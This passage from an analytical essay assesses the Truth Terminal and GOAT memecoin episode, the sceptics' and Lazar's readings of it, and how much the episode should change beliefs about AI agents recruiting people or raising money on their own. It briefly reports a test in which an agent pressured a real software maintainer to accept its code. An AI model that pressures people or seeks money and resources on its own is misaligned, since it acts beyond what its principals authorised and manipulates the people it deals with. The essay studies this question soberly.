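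Something that was not recruitment can still be harmful. GOAT's buyers gave value to the tokens in the persona's wallet whether or not the persona had persuaded them to buy. A system could benefit from motives it did nothing to create, although helpers who become suspicious can stop helping.

The human role in a past case is also weak evidence about later models, which may need less help than a Llama model from early 2024 did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that, during a deliberately permissive test, pressed a real software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

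In the earlier calculation, an observer who wrongly moved from 10 to 74 per cent should return to about 12 per cent on discovering an operator, not to zero. To go below 10 per cent, the observer needs evidence of failure, such as an agent that had a fair chance to recruit people unaided and did not. With the same invented figures, such a failure has a probability of 0.5 if models have this ability and 0.98 if they lack it, so one verified failure would reduce the belief that they have it to about 5 per cent. Exposing the human behind an account is not a failure of this kind, because the model never had to recruit anyone alone.

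### The dismissal and the early warning

Both kinds of error are relevant to the October 2024 dispute between the sceptics, who dismissed the affair as a crypto story, and Lazar, who called it a "harbinger".

The sceptics have the better case about the model's abilities. Ayrey and the traders could have produced most of the outcome, with the main exception of Andreessen's grant, even if the model had been much less persuasive. The episode should therefore barely have raised anyone's estimate of how persuasive AI is.

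Their conclusion that the story was therefore not about AI is weaker. Crypto is one of the easiest places for a system without a bank account to get money, since anyone can send tokens to a wallet and nobody has to check who controls it. If traders will send large amounts of coins to a joke account because they think it is an AI, that is relevant to AI however little talent the model has, even though it results from the traders' habits.

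Lazar's reading accounts for this, but one example can't show how often a model, its operator and a crowd of traders will combine to move large sums. Lazar also expected that going from promoting memecoins to having agents invest in real stocks would be "trivially easy", and that new kinds of flash crashes would follow. He based this on the progress of AI models and the history of high-frequency trading. The GOAT affair adds little support for his prediction, because Truth Terminal's model never traded anything.

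An early warning is also hard to refute if it has no deadline. Supporters can count every strange new agent as confirmation and explain the absence of new cases as a delay. The prediction would be more useful if it specified an event that could fail to happen. One such prediction is that within two years an agent will obtain $10,000 from strangers who expect no profit, with logs showing that no person chose its messages. ColonistOne and the iLands agents fell far short of this. Truth Terminal raised more than that from a stranger, but nobody has published the logs, if anyone kept them.

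In October 2024, one could reasonably have accepted the sceptics' low estimate of the model and still followed Lazar's advice to study how such agents interact with people and markets. The two positions conflict only if a weak model can't be powerful in combination with them.
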